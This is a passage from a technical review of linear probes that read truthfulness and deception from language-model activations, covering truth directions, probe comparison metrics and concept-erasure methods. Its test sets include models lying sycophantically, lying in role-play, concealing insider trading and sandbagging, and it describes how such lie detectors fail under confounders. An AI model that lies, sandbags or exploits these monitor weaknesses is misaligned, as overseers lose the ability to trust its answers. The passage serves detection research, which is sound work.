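The researchers compared two linear probes trained on the same activations with different labels. The accuracy probe learned to predict whether the model's answer was correct, and the semantic entropy probe learned to predict whether the model was uncertain. To make the uncertainty labels, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all ten agree and grows as the answers spread over more meanings. They then split the questions into high and low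 entropy. They didn't need to know the correct answers to make these labels.

On held-out questions from the training datasets, the two probes were about equally good at predicting wrong answers. On the left-out dataset, the semantic entropy probe was ahead in every model. Its average lead in AUROC, in points on a scale of 100, was:

| Model | Length of answers | Lead on the left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
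| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | Long | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 6.2 |

Pooling three datasets was therefore not enough to make the accuracy probe rely on the information that transfers best. Kossen and colleagues suggested that the probe may learn which subjects a model answers well in the training data, which helps little when the subjects change. They also suggested uncertainty is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and noisy labels.

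Probes that predict uncertainty can also rely on shortcuts. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues thought that Llama-2-7B's very high scores for predicting entropy on BioASQ, even from early layers, came largely from recognising this type of question. Entropy is also zero when a model repeats the same misconception in all ten samples. A probe that predicts entropy can therefore transfer better to a new dataset and still miss the errors that a truth probe is most needed to catch.

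### Choosing what goes into the pool

Since the variety of examples matters more than their number, researchers might do better to choose data that break a particular spurious relation. For example, one test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, run on Llama 3.3 70B, pairs a correct answer that breaks a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that obeys it, so a probe that relies on obedience ranks false answers above true ones. The existing probe with the most training data, 129,776 responses from a single dataset, had an AUROC of 0.032 on this test.

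The researchers then built a small training mix of simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. In a third of the examples, the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so a true answer went against the instruction. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on the same test, while a similar probe trained without the examples containing that instruction scored 0.105. The researchers called this unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove that confounder.

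A less closely matched test used answers from 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so the prompt alone couldn't distinguish them. The new probe reached 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the similar probe and 0.901 for the one trained on the most data. True answers again went against the system prompt, so this test doesn't show how well the probe would work with a confounder that nobody had thought to include in training.

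## Truth directions shared by all domains and directions confined to one

Training on more domains can produce a probe that works in a new domain only if the new domain shares a truth direction with the old ones. Researchers disagree about how often domains share one. Some have found a single general truth direction and a second direction that depends on whether a statement is negated. Others have found a separate direction for each task, with little similarity between them. A more recent view is that some directions are general, some are shared by only some domains, and some are specific to one domain.

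### A general direction and a polarity direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave LLaMA3-8B true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical elements. They also made a negated copy of each dataset by inserting the word "not". They approximated each activation as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μᵢ is the mean activation of dataset i, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but it is reversed for negated ones, so that the false ones lie further along it.

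They estimated both vectors by least squares. If all four combinations of truth and polarity are equally common, t_G is half the difference between the true and false means after centring each dataset. An existing kind of probe can therefore find the general direction, as long as its training data include both polarities.

The formula also predicts when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail. A mean-difference probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. After centring, true negated statements lie at t_G − t_P on average, so their average score is

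(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe therefore works on negated statements if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction, and inverts if it is shorter. This fits what Poulis and colleagues found in a closely related model, where the probe inverted in early layers and recovered in deeper ones. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12, where the two directions were about equally strong. The predicted score there is close to zero, and their affirmative probe failed to separate true negated statements from false ones.

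Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth. A probe's accuracy on its own training task doesn't reveal this stage.

Some inversions may come from surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only a statement's words and short word sequences. A word classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another had an accuracy of 0.00 on statements that one number is smaller than another. This makes sense, because a statement that starts with a large number is usually true in the first set and false in the second. The probe from a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the one from a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. But wording can't explain every transfer. After training on both sets of number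 statements, the word classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish vocabulary, while both probes scored 0.97.

### How far the general direction reaches

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions by leaving out one topic at a time. Along t_G, AUROC was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements about the left-out topic. Along t_P, it was close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones.

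They then built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It projects an activation onto t_G and onto another direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences, and applies logistic regression to the resulting two numbers. The classifier needs the second number because the two kinds of sentence have slightly different best thresholds. Average accuracy was:

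| Method | Unseen topics | Lies and truthful replies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Mean difference | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

On unseen topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD once the training data included both polarities. These topics were similar in form to the training data, so the test doesn't show how the probes would do on a different kind of task.

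The role-play test was a larger change. The model answered questions in scenarios such as selling a house, with or without a reason to lie. Of 208 answers, the test used the 49 lies and 55 truthful replies that one of the researchers judged unambiguous. The prompts with an incentive to lie had different content from those without one, so a probe could also have picked up something in the prompt.

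Bürger and colleagues looked for further truth directions. They centred each dataset, averaged its true and false statements separately, and measured how these averages varied. Two directions explained more than 60% of that variance, and they closely matched t_G and t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements translated into German, did not produce a third large direction.

After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They concluded that individual topics also have smaller features of their own that correlate with truth. Balancing the topics in the training data helps keep these features out of the estimate of t_G.

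Tasks that require several steps are harder to explain in terms of shared and domain-specific directions. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country, and tested it on counts over five cities. AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task. The activations therefore carried information about the truth of the longer counts, but mostly not along the direction that worked for the short ones. Probes also did worse on the counting tasks themselves as soon as the list grew from two cities to three, perhaps because the model can judge a list of two by checking each city without counting.

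The same happened in arithmetic, where a probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic and long counts. A given layer may therefore have a clear truth direction for one task and hardly any for another. Longer tasks also used longer statements, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

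### A separate direction for each task

The case for separate directions comes mainly from *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Its probes predicted whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, as judged by another language model. The paper used seven datasets, of which four contained general questions, one biology questions, and two arithmetic problems. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at its last layer.

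Probes transferred fairly well among three sets of factual questions but poorly to and from biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the probes for two of the factual sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. The researchers described similarities below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term. These probes may still have had a good deal in common, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, and about 95% of random pairs of directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

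The study also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These probes mostly used different coordinates for different tasks. The overlap was less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, but more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Low overlap is only weak evidence of different mechanisms, since several coordinates may carry the same information. The same caveat applies to the hallucination neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi selected.

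Direct tests of transfer are more convincing. For each of seven datasets, a probe trained on the other six did substantially worse than a probe trained on the dataset itself. A weighted sum of the six other datasets' probes also did worse, even though the weights were chosen using labels from the held-out dataset. A more complex classifier, which routed each activation among 16 small neural networks, did no better on the held-out dataset than a linear probe.

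These results show that the best direction for a task lies outside the span of the other tasks' probes, but they do not rule out a shared direction. If all tasks shared a truth direction and each also had a useful one of its own, a combination of the other probes could recover the shared direction but would still perform worse than the target task's own probe.

The researchers also argued for orthogonality on the grounds that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and that overlapping probes would have interfered with one another. But the sum's good performance does not show that the probes were orthogonal, because adding seven identical probes gives a longer version of the same probe, which ranks answers in the same way.

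Some of the disagreement with Bürger and colleagues may come from the labels. They labeled statements as true or false regardless of what the model would have answered, whereas these probes had to predict the model's own mistakes. Kossen and colleagues suggested that such a probe partly learns which subjects a model answers well, and those subjects would change from task to task even if the truth direction stayed the same.

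The loss also affects the choice of threshold. With default thresholds, probes tested on a task missing from training accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% at the 80th percentile of the tests. Setting thresholds conservatively from several training tasks reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

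*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that both camps are partly right. Its main experiments used new datasets covering five types of truth:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | A judgement of whether an action is wrong |

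Another language model wrote the true and false claims for every type except ethical truth, whose claims came from an existing dataset. The researchers then added two sets about lying.

For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to learn what it would answer without pressure. They then asked again, adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest example, the same user proposed the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement.

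For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expected false statements, they labelled false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the model's response. The researchers chose the layer and probe type based on how well probes transferred between the five types of truth, so those transfer results may look slightly better than they would have with independently chosen settings.

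Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on one type of truth also worked well on the others. For example, the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical truth. These probes transferred well to some tests of deception from earlier studies, but reached only about 0.55 on the two new lying sets. In the other direction, the sycophancy probe reached 0.60 on definitional truth.

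The reversed labels partly explain why the expectation-inverted probe scored only about 0.28 on the five types. Training on the expectation-inverted set would fully reverse a probe that tracked only factual truth, giving it an AUROC near 0 on ordinary statements. The actual score is between that and the 0.5 expected if nothing transferred.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, adding the missing context to the training data also corrected an inverted probe, raising AUROC on conversations with rivals from 0.006 to 1.000.

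But both probes were trained on every kind of data they were tested on. The results show that one direction can work on all of these kinds, but not that a direction learned from some of them would work on the rest. Liu and colleagues' test on unseen tasks is more direct evidence on that question.

The joint direction may also be a sum of perpendicular truth directions, one for each domain. Suppose there are ten domains, and in each the true and false means are ten standard deviations of noise apart. A probe along the sum of the ten directions separates the means by 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations in each domain, for an AUROC of 0.99. In an eleventh domain whose truth direction is perpendicular to the other ten, its AUROC would be 0.5. This explanation requires true and false statements to be very well separated within each domain. If each domain's own probe had an AUROC of only 0.95, the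 probe along the sum would reach just 0.70. The transfers between types of truth are better evidence of a shared direction.

How much the domains share may also depend on how a model was trained. The researchers compared chat models with the base models they were made from. Probes trained on every type of truth except ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. In Qwen models, this drop from base to chat appeared only when the probes were more strongly regularised.

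### A cosine weighted by the data

Ordinary cosine similarity can make two probes look different when they behave almost alike. In an invented example, activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but they differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which barely changes.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore compares probes with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

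cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. In the example, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. It is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

The weighting made a large difference in the study, where the activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mostly along far fewer directions. The researchers measured the similarity between each probe and one trained on the target dataset, then used it to predict the first probe's AUROC on that dataset. A linear fit explained 98% of the variation in AUROC with the weighted cosine and 56% with the ordinary one.

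Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explained why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements in the target dataset, measured in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the labels balanced, and the target's own probe separates them very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

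where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities level off as s grows, at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line:

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.56·cos_Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

In further tests on three models, several layers, and tasks such as gender classification, the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. With mean-difference probes, the weighted cosine explained less, at 79%.

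The weighted cosine is a better way to compare probes, but it cannot be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled domain. Calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the target domain, and a researcher with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. It is also unsurprising that a probe does well when its scores correlate strongly with those of a good probe.

The result weakens arguments that rest on ordinary cosines. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, the cosine between two probes explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell on transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports ordinary cosines of at most 0.31, and mostly below 0.17 in absolute value, between correctness directions from three question sets in five models. These directions might produce more similar scores than the cosines suggest. The result doesn't affect the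 failed transfers to biology and arithmetic, which don't depend on how the angle between probes is measured.

### Extracting the general directions first

A probe trained on one domain may combine general and specific directions, so training on that domain alone can't separate them. The researchers behind the spectrum hypothesis used a procedure called Stratified INLP, based on an earlier method, iterative nullspace projection. It works as follows:

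1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its weight vector to length 1, giving v.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing x with x − (v·x)v.
3. Repeat both steps to get several general directions at right angles to one another.
4. On what remains, repeat the process with each domain separately to get specific directions.

In an invented example with two domains, true statements are at (1, 1, 0) in the first domain and (1, 0, 1) in the second, and false statements are at the opposite points. The first coordinate separates true from false statements in both domains, while each of the others does so in only one. A mean-difference probe trained on both domains points along (2, 1, 1), which is 35° from the general direction (1, 0, 0). With ten such domains, the angle would be 18°, so adding domains brings the probe closer to the general direction.

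Removing the direction (2, 1, 1) eliminates the general coordinate and moves the true statements to (0, ½, −½) in the first domain and (0, −½, ½) in the second. A new probe trained on the first domain then points along (0, 1, −1). It separates true from false in that domain but reverses them in the second. With ten domains, the probe's average score on true statements in each of the other nine would be −1/9 of its score in its own domain, which could easily look like chance with noise.

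In the real data, the first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test about concealing insider trading. The next four were also accurate across domains. Before looking for directions specific to one domain, the researchers removed those shared by smaller groups of domains. According to the main text, they removed three directions for four of the types of truth and six for the definitional, empirical and fictional sets. The appendix gives different counts, which bring the total removed to 21 or 22 rather than 14.

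Most of the directions found after that were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. As the example shows, the procedure tends to produce low accuracy elsewhere, so the accuracy that remained within each domain is more informative. These directions might represent a particular kind of truth or traces of how a dataset's false statements were written, and accuracy alone can't show which. The researchers acknowledged that their model-written datasets may contain spurious features.

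### Steering with general and specific directions

The researchers also tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They extracted one general direction and 14 specific ones from Llama-3.1-8B, this time including factual datasets from earlier studies. They added a multiple of each direction to the model's activations while it processed factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

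On average, the specific directions increased this difference by 0.05, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

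The researchers suggested two explanations. One is that the test used factual questions, which suited the specific directions from factual datasets, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The other is that the general direction is only a combination of specific ones, and the model uses only the specific ones to produce its answers. The sum of ten perpendicular directions in the earlier example would be such a direction, accurate in every training domain but with no role of its own in the model.

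The effect of steering may also depend on the type of probe. In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment, logistic directions changed the model's answers much less than mean-difference directions did, although both classified statements about equally well. A weak or harmful effect on answers therefore doesn't show that a direction is a poor detector.

### Directions shared by some domains

The researchers also looked for directions shared by some domains but not all. They used the concept-erasure method LEACE to remove the information that separated true from false in one domain, then trained new probes on the others. The new probes still worked in their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain. This is what we'd expect if different groups of domains share different directions.

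The researchers also fitted a model that allowed a separate set of directions for every combination of domains. In the fitted model, the transfers came mainly from directions shared among three to six domains, rather than from directions shared by all or confined to one. The model penalises using many sets of directions, and other combinations might fit nearly as well, so the range of three to six is less certain than the general pattern.

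Such partial sharing is a problem for invariance training. A probe trained to behave the same way on definitional, empirical and fictional statements may learn a direction that only those three domains share. It would pass every comparison between its training domains but could still fail on sycophantic lying.

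## Removing directions that identify the template or domain

Researchers can also remove the directions that distinguish templates or domains, then train the truth probe on what remains. Four methods do this, and they differ mainly in the labels they need.

| Method | Needed to fit it | Needed for a new statement | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-domain centring | The domain of every activation | The new domain's mean | Everything except the domain means |
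| Iterative nullspace projection | The domain of every activation | Nothing | Nonlinear traces of the domain |
| LEACE | The domain of every activation | Nothing | Nonlinear traces, and linear ones among true or false statements alone |
| Cluster normalisation | Contrast pairs, no labels | Whole-dataset normalisation, in the original tests | Features that interact with truth |

### Centring and repeated projection

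Per-domain centring subtracts each domain's mean activation, as Burns and colleagues did for templates and datasets. This removes any shift shared by all of a domain's activations, but it doesn't change how widely they spread or how the domain's other features correlate with truth.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. To apply it to two domains, a researcher trains a linear classifier to tell them apart, scales its weight vector to a unit vector v, and replaces every activation x with x − (v·x)v. That classifier is now useless, but another direction may still partly identify the domain, so the researcher trains a new classifier and repeats the process until none beats guessing the more common domain. (Stratified INLP, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, applies the same procedure to truth instead of the domain.)

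Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. This was expected because they had aimed only to stop linear classifiers.

INLP also removes a lot of unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between group means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP did. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the methods by removing 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of BERT, an older language model. INLP used 765 projections, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 14.6%. Removing 765 random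 directions lowered it to 4.9%, so the fall under INLP is weak evidence that BERT relies on the tags. LEACE used 45 projections and left accuracy at 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%.

### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no repeated training. *LEACE* (2023) gives the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the activations. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the whitened directions along which the domain means differ. LEACE centres and whitens the activation, isolates the part that distinguishes the domains, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it from the original activation.

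With two domains the formula simplifies. If δ is the difference between their means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations,

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how much x resembles one domain rather than the other, and LEACE subtracts the fraction times δ from x. If the domains are the same size, the fraction averages +½ in one and −½ in the other, so the subtraction moves both domain means to μ.

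For every convex loss, including logistic loss, no linear predictor can predict the domain better than a constant if and only if every domain has the same mean activation. The "if" direction has a short proof. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss within a domain is at least its loss on that domain's mean activation. If all domains share a mean, the predictor's output at that mean is the same for every domain, so it can't beat a constant predictor that always gives that output. Among all maps of the form Ax + b that make the domain means equal, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

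Per-domain centring also makes the means equal, so it has the same guarantee. However, it requires knowing each statement's domain, while LEACE applies one fixed map to every activation.

The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the map. He, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, on new data from the same domains, the squared difference remaining between the means is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. A map fitted to a few thousand activations of 4,096 numbers each may therefore leave a noticeable difference. They also pointed out that a logistic classifier retrained on the fitting data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this common check doesn't measure how well the map works on new data.

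The guarantee doesn't extend to a domain left out of fitting either. With 41 training datasets, LEACE removes at most 40 directions. If a new dataset's offset pointed in a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, LEACE would remove about 1% of its squared length. Datasets probably differ along some of the same directions, so the real share is likely higher.

### Two ways erasure goes wrong

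In the invented example, true statements average (1, c) and false ones average (−1, −c). When half of each domain's statements are true, all the domain means are equal, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. In case B, where c is 2 and 1 in the two training domains, the mean-difference probe still has a held-out AUROC of 0.06.

The two training domains do differ nonlinearly, because the product of the two coordinates averages 2 in one and 1 in the other. A method that also erased quadratic information could target this difference. But *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that every quadratic erasure method it tested backfired in at least some experiments. It recommends caution with these methods and calls LEACE reliable.

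The opposite problem arises when the share of true statements differs between domains. If 80% of the statements in one domain are true and 20% in the other, the truth coordinate averages +0.6 in the first and −0.6 in the second, so it helps identify the domain.

In case A, where c is 2 and −2, the domain means become (0.6, 1.2) and (−0.6, 1.2). They differ only in the truth coordinate, so LEACE removes that coordinate entirely. Over the two domains together, the remaining spurious coordinate has the same distribution for true and false statements, so a probe trained on it can't learn to tell them apart. Erasure lowers the AUROC of a pooled mean-difference probe in the held-out domain from 0.92 to 0.5.

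Centring does far less harm here because it shifts all of a domain's activations by the same amount. The gap between true and false statements within each domain is therefore still 2, and the pooled mean-difference probe still points along the truth coordinate.

INLP has the same weakness as LEACE. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a classifier trained to find one property will usually also use features correlated with it. If true statements are more common in one domain, the domain classifier will rely partly on truth, and projecting out its direction removes some of the truth signal.

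Complete loss is an extreme case, because real domains also differ in topic and style. Suppose a third coordinate averages +3 in the first domain and −3 in the second, for true and false statements alike. Without erasure, the mean-difference probe in the 80/20 example puts more weight on this coordinate than on the truth coordinate, and its AUROC in the held-out domain falls to 0.75. LEACE now removes a mixture of the truth coordinate and the third coordinate, leaving the truth coordinate minus 0.2 times the third. AUROC in the held-out domain rises to 0.92.

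So erasure can help when domains have large offsets and unequal shares of true statements. But in this example, giving true and false statements equal weight within each domain also raises AUROC to 0.92 without removing anything. With balanced weights, LEACE would remove only the third coordinate.

### Erasing differences among true statements and among false ones

He and colleagues proved that these difficulties aren't specific to LEACE. Suppose a score depends only on truth, averaging +1 on true statements and −1 on false ones. It then averages +0.6 in a domain where 80% of statements are true and −0.6 in one where 20% are. Any erasure method that makes averages equal across domains rules out such a score. A linear probe that still detects truth after erasure must offset this difference, either by shifting its scores between domains or by separating true from false more widely in one domain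 than in the other.

Preserving the correlation between activations and truth labels during erasure doesn't solve this. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE, a version of LEACE that preserves this correlation. But they proved that if two methods remove the same directions, an unregularised logistic probe trained after erasure makes the same predictions with either. SPLICE can make a difference if the probe is regularised or was trained before erasure. SPLICE has no solution when truth and the domain lie along the same direction, as they do in the two-coordinate 80/20 example.

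Task-conditional LEACE, by He and colleagues, instead removes the difference between domain means among true statements and the difference among false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues used a similar idea in 2020, when they trained each INLP classifier on examples from a single class of the main task.

This version works well in the invented example. In case B, true statements average (1, 2) in one training domain and (1, 1) in the other. The difference is (0, 1), so the method removes the spurious coordinate and keeps the truth coordinate, even though the overall domain means are equal. The table gives the AUROC of a mean-difference probe in a held-out domain with c = −2.

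| Training domains | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: c = 2 and 1, half true | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| C: c = 2 and 2, half true | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A: c = 2 and −2, 80% and 20% true | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A with the third coordinate, 80% and 20% true | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Case C still fails because the spurious coordinate behaves identically in both domains. A different problem would arise if the truth direction changed between domains. If true statements lie along u in one domain and along a perpendicular direction v in the other, the method removes u − v and leaves u + v, which pooled training finds anyway.

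Fitting task-conditional LEACE requires truth and domain labels, but applying it to a new statement requires neither. He and colleagues tested it on image embeddings, the activations of vision models. In 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE made the collapsed lung harder to detect with a linear probe. The task-conditional version recovered most of that loss and, among patients with the same diagnosis, hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. On pairs of attributes in face photographs, it helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. Nobody seems to have tried it on truth probes.

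### Normalising clusters when there are no labels

Researchers may not know which properties distract a probe, or have labels for them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* describes a method for this situation, designed for CCS and CRC-TPC, the probes that learn from contrast pairs without truth labels:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair, (x⁺ + x⁻)/2.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm. The researchers used HDBSCAN, which doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
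3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from every "Yes" activation and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for "No".
4. Train one probe on the normalised pairs from all the clusters.

The first step averages the two activations in each pair so that truth doesn't affect the clustering. One text in each pair is true and the other is false. If truth shifts the activations by equal and opposite amounts, then x⁺ = s + tθ and x⁻ = s − tθ, where t is +1 or −1. The average is s, which contains only what the two texts share, such as the topic or a distracting word.

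A word that appears in both texts should cancel in x⁺ − x⁻ and not mislead the probe. The researchers explained why it still does by supposing that the model also represents combinations, such as "Yes" together with "banana". Suppose truth changes the difference by ±1 along one direction, and the combination changes it by +3 for "banana" and −3 for "shed" along another. Centring the whole dataset leaves both, and CRC-TPC finds the word's direction because the variance along it is nine times that along the truth direction. Within a cluster that contains only "banana", the +3 is constant, so centring removes it. Combinations of the word with truth itself would remain.

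The shared part s can contain information that determines the right answer. In film reviews, for example, both texts contain the review, so s may reflect its sentiment. If clustering separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the completion "positive" would be true throughout one cluster, and subtracting the cluster mean would remove the truth signal. The researchers acknowledged that the method depends on the averages containing no information about the answer, which they said seemed to hold in practice but might need more investigation.

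In 2024 they tested the method on Mistral-7B. For one test they added one random word to half of a set of film-review prompts and another word to the other half. In a second test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. Accuracy on held-out reviews was:

| Distraction | Probe | Normalised over the whole dataset | Normalised by cluster | Logistic regression with labels |
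|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word | CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

These are large gains for three of the four probes, but logistic regression did better without cluster normalisation, so labels alone were enough to make it largely insensitive to the word. The chosen distraction was also easy to isolate, since two fixed words split the data into two clear groups. The test reviews came from the same dataset and used the same prompts as the training reviews, so the results don't show that the probes would transfer to a new domain.

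In a third experiment, the researchers asked about common misconceptions with either a plain prompt or one that introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. CRC-TPC scored 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.79 with the professor prompt, and cluster normalisation changed neither score. CCS scores changed by at most 0.01. The researchers concluded that their method removes distractions but can't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

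### Erasure before truth and deception probing

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether erasing template or dataset identity improves a truth or deception probe on held-out data. EleutherAI applied LEACE to paraphrase identity before fitting VINC-S, but didn't report results without it. It would take little compute to leave out one domain at a time and compare four probes: an ordinary one, one trained with balanced weights, one trained after LEACE, and one trained after task-conditional LEACE. AUROC should be computed within the left-out domain, so that correcting a shift between domains isn't mistaken for better detection.

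Some existing deception datasets would be unsuitable for such a test. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about the others, in all six transfers. But every lie came from the same role-play template and every honest answer from a short, direct question, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. LEACE can't show whether it did. Template and label coincide, so making the template means equal would also make the honest and deceptive means equal, leaving a linear probe with nothing to use. The test would need honest and deceptive answers under both templates.

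The closest positive result comes from choosing directions by their apparent meaning. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios only. This single training domain gave them no domain difference to erase, so they instead found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. For each direction, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples, described the contrast between them, and rated how well it was likely to generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 directions that received the top score in two runs and trained a new probe on those alone.

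AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A probe that used the 19 directions with the most variance did much worse on both, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer directions.

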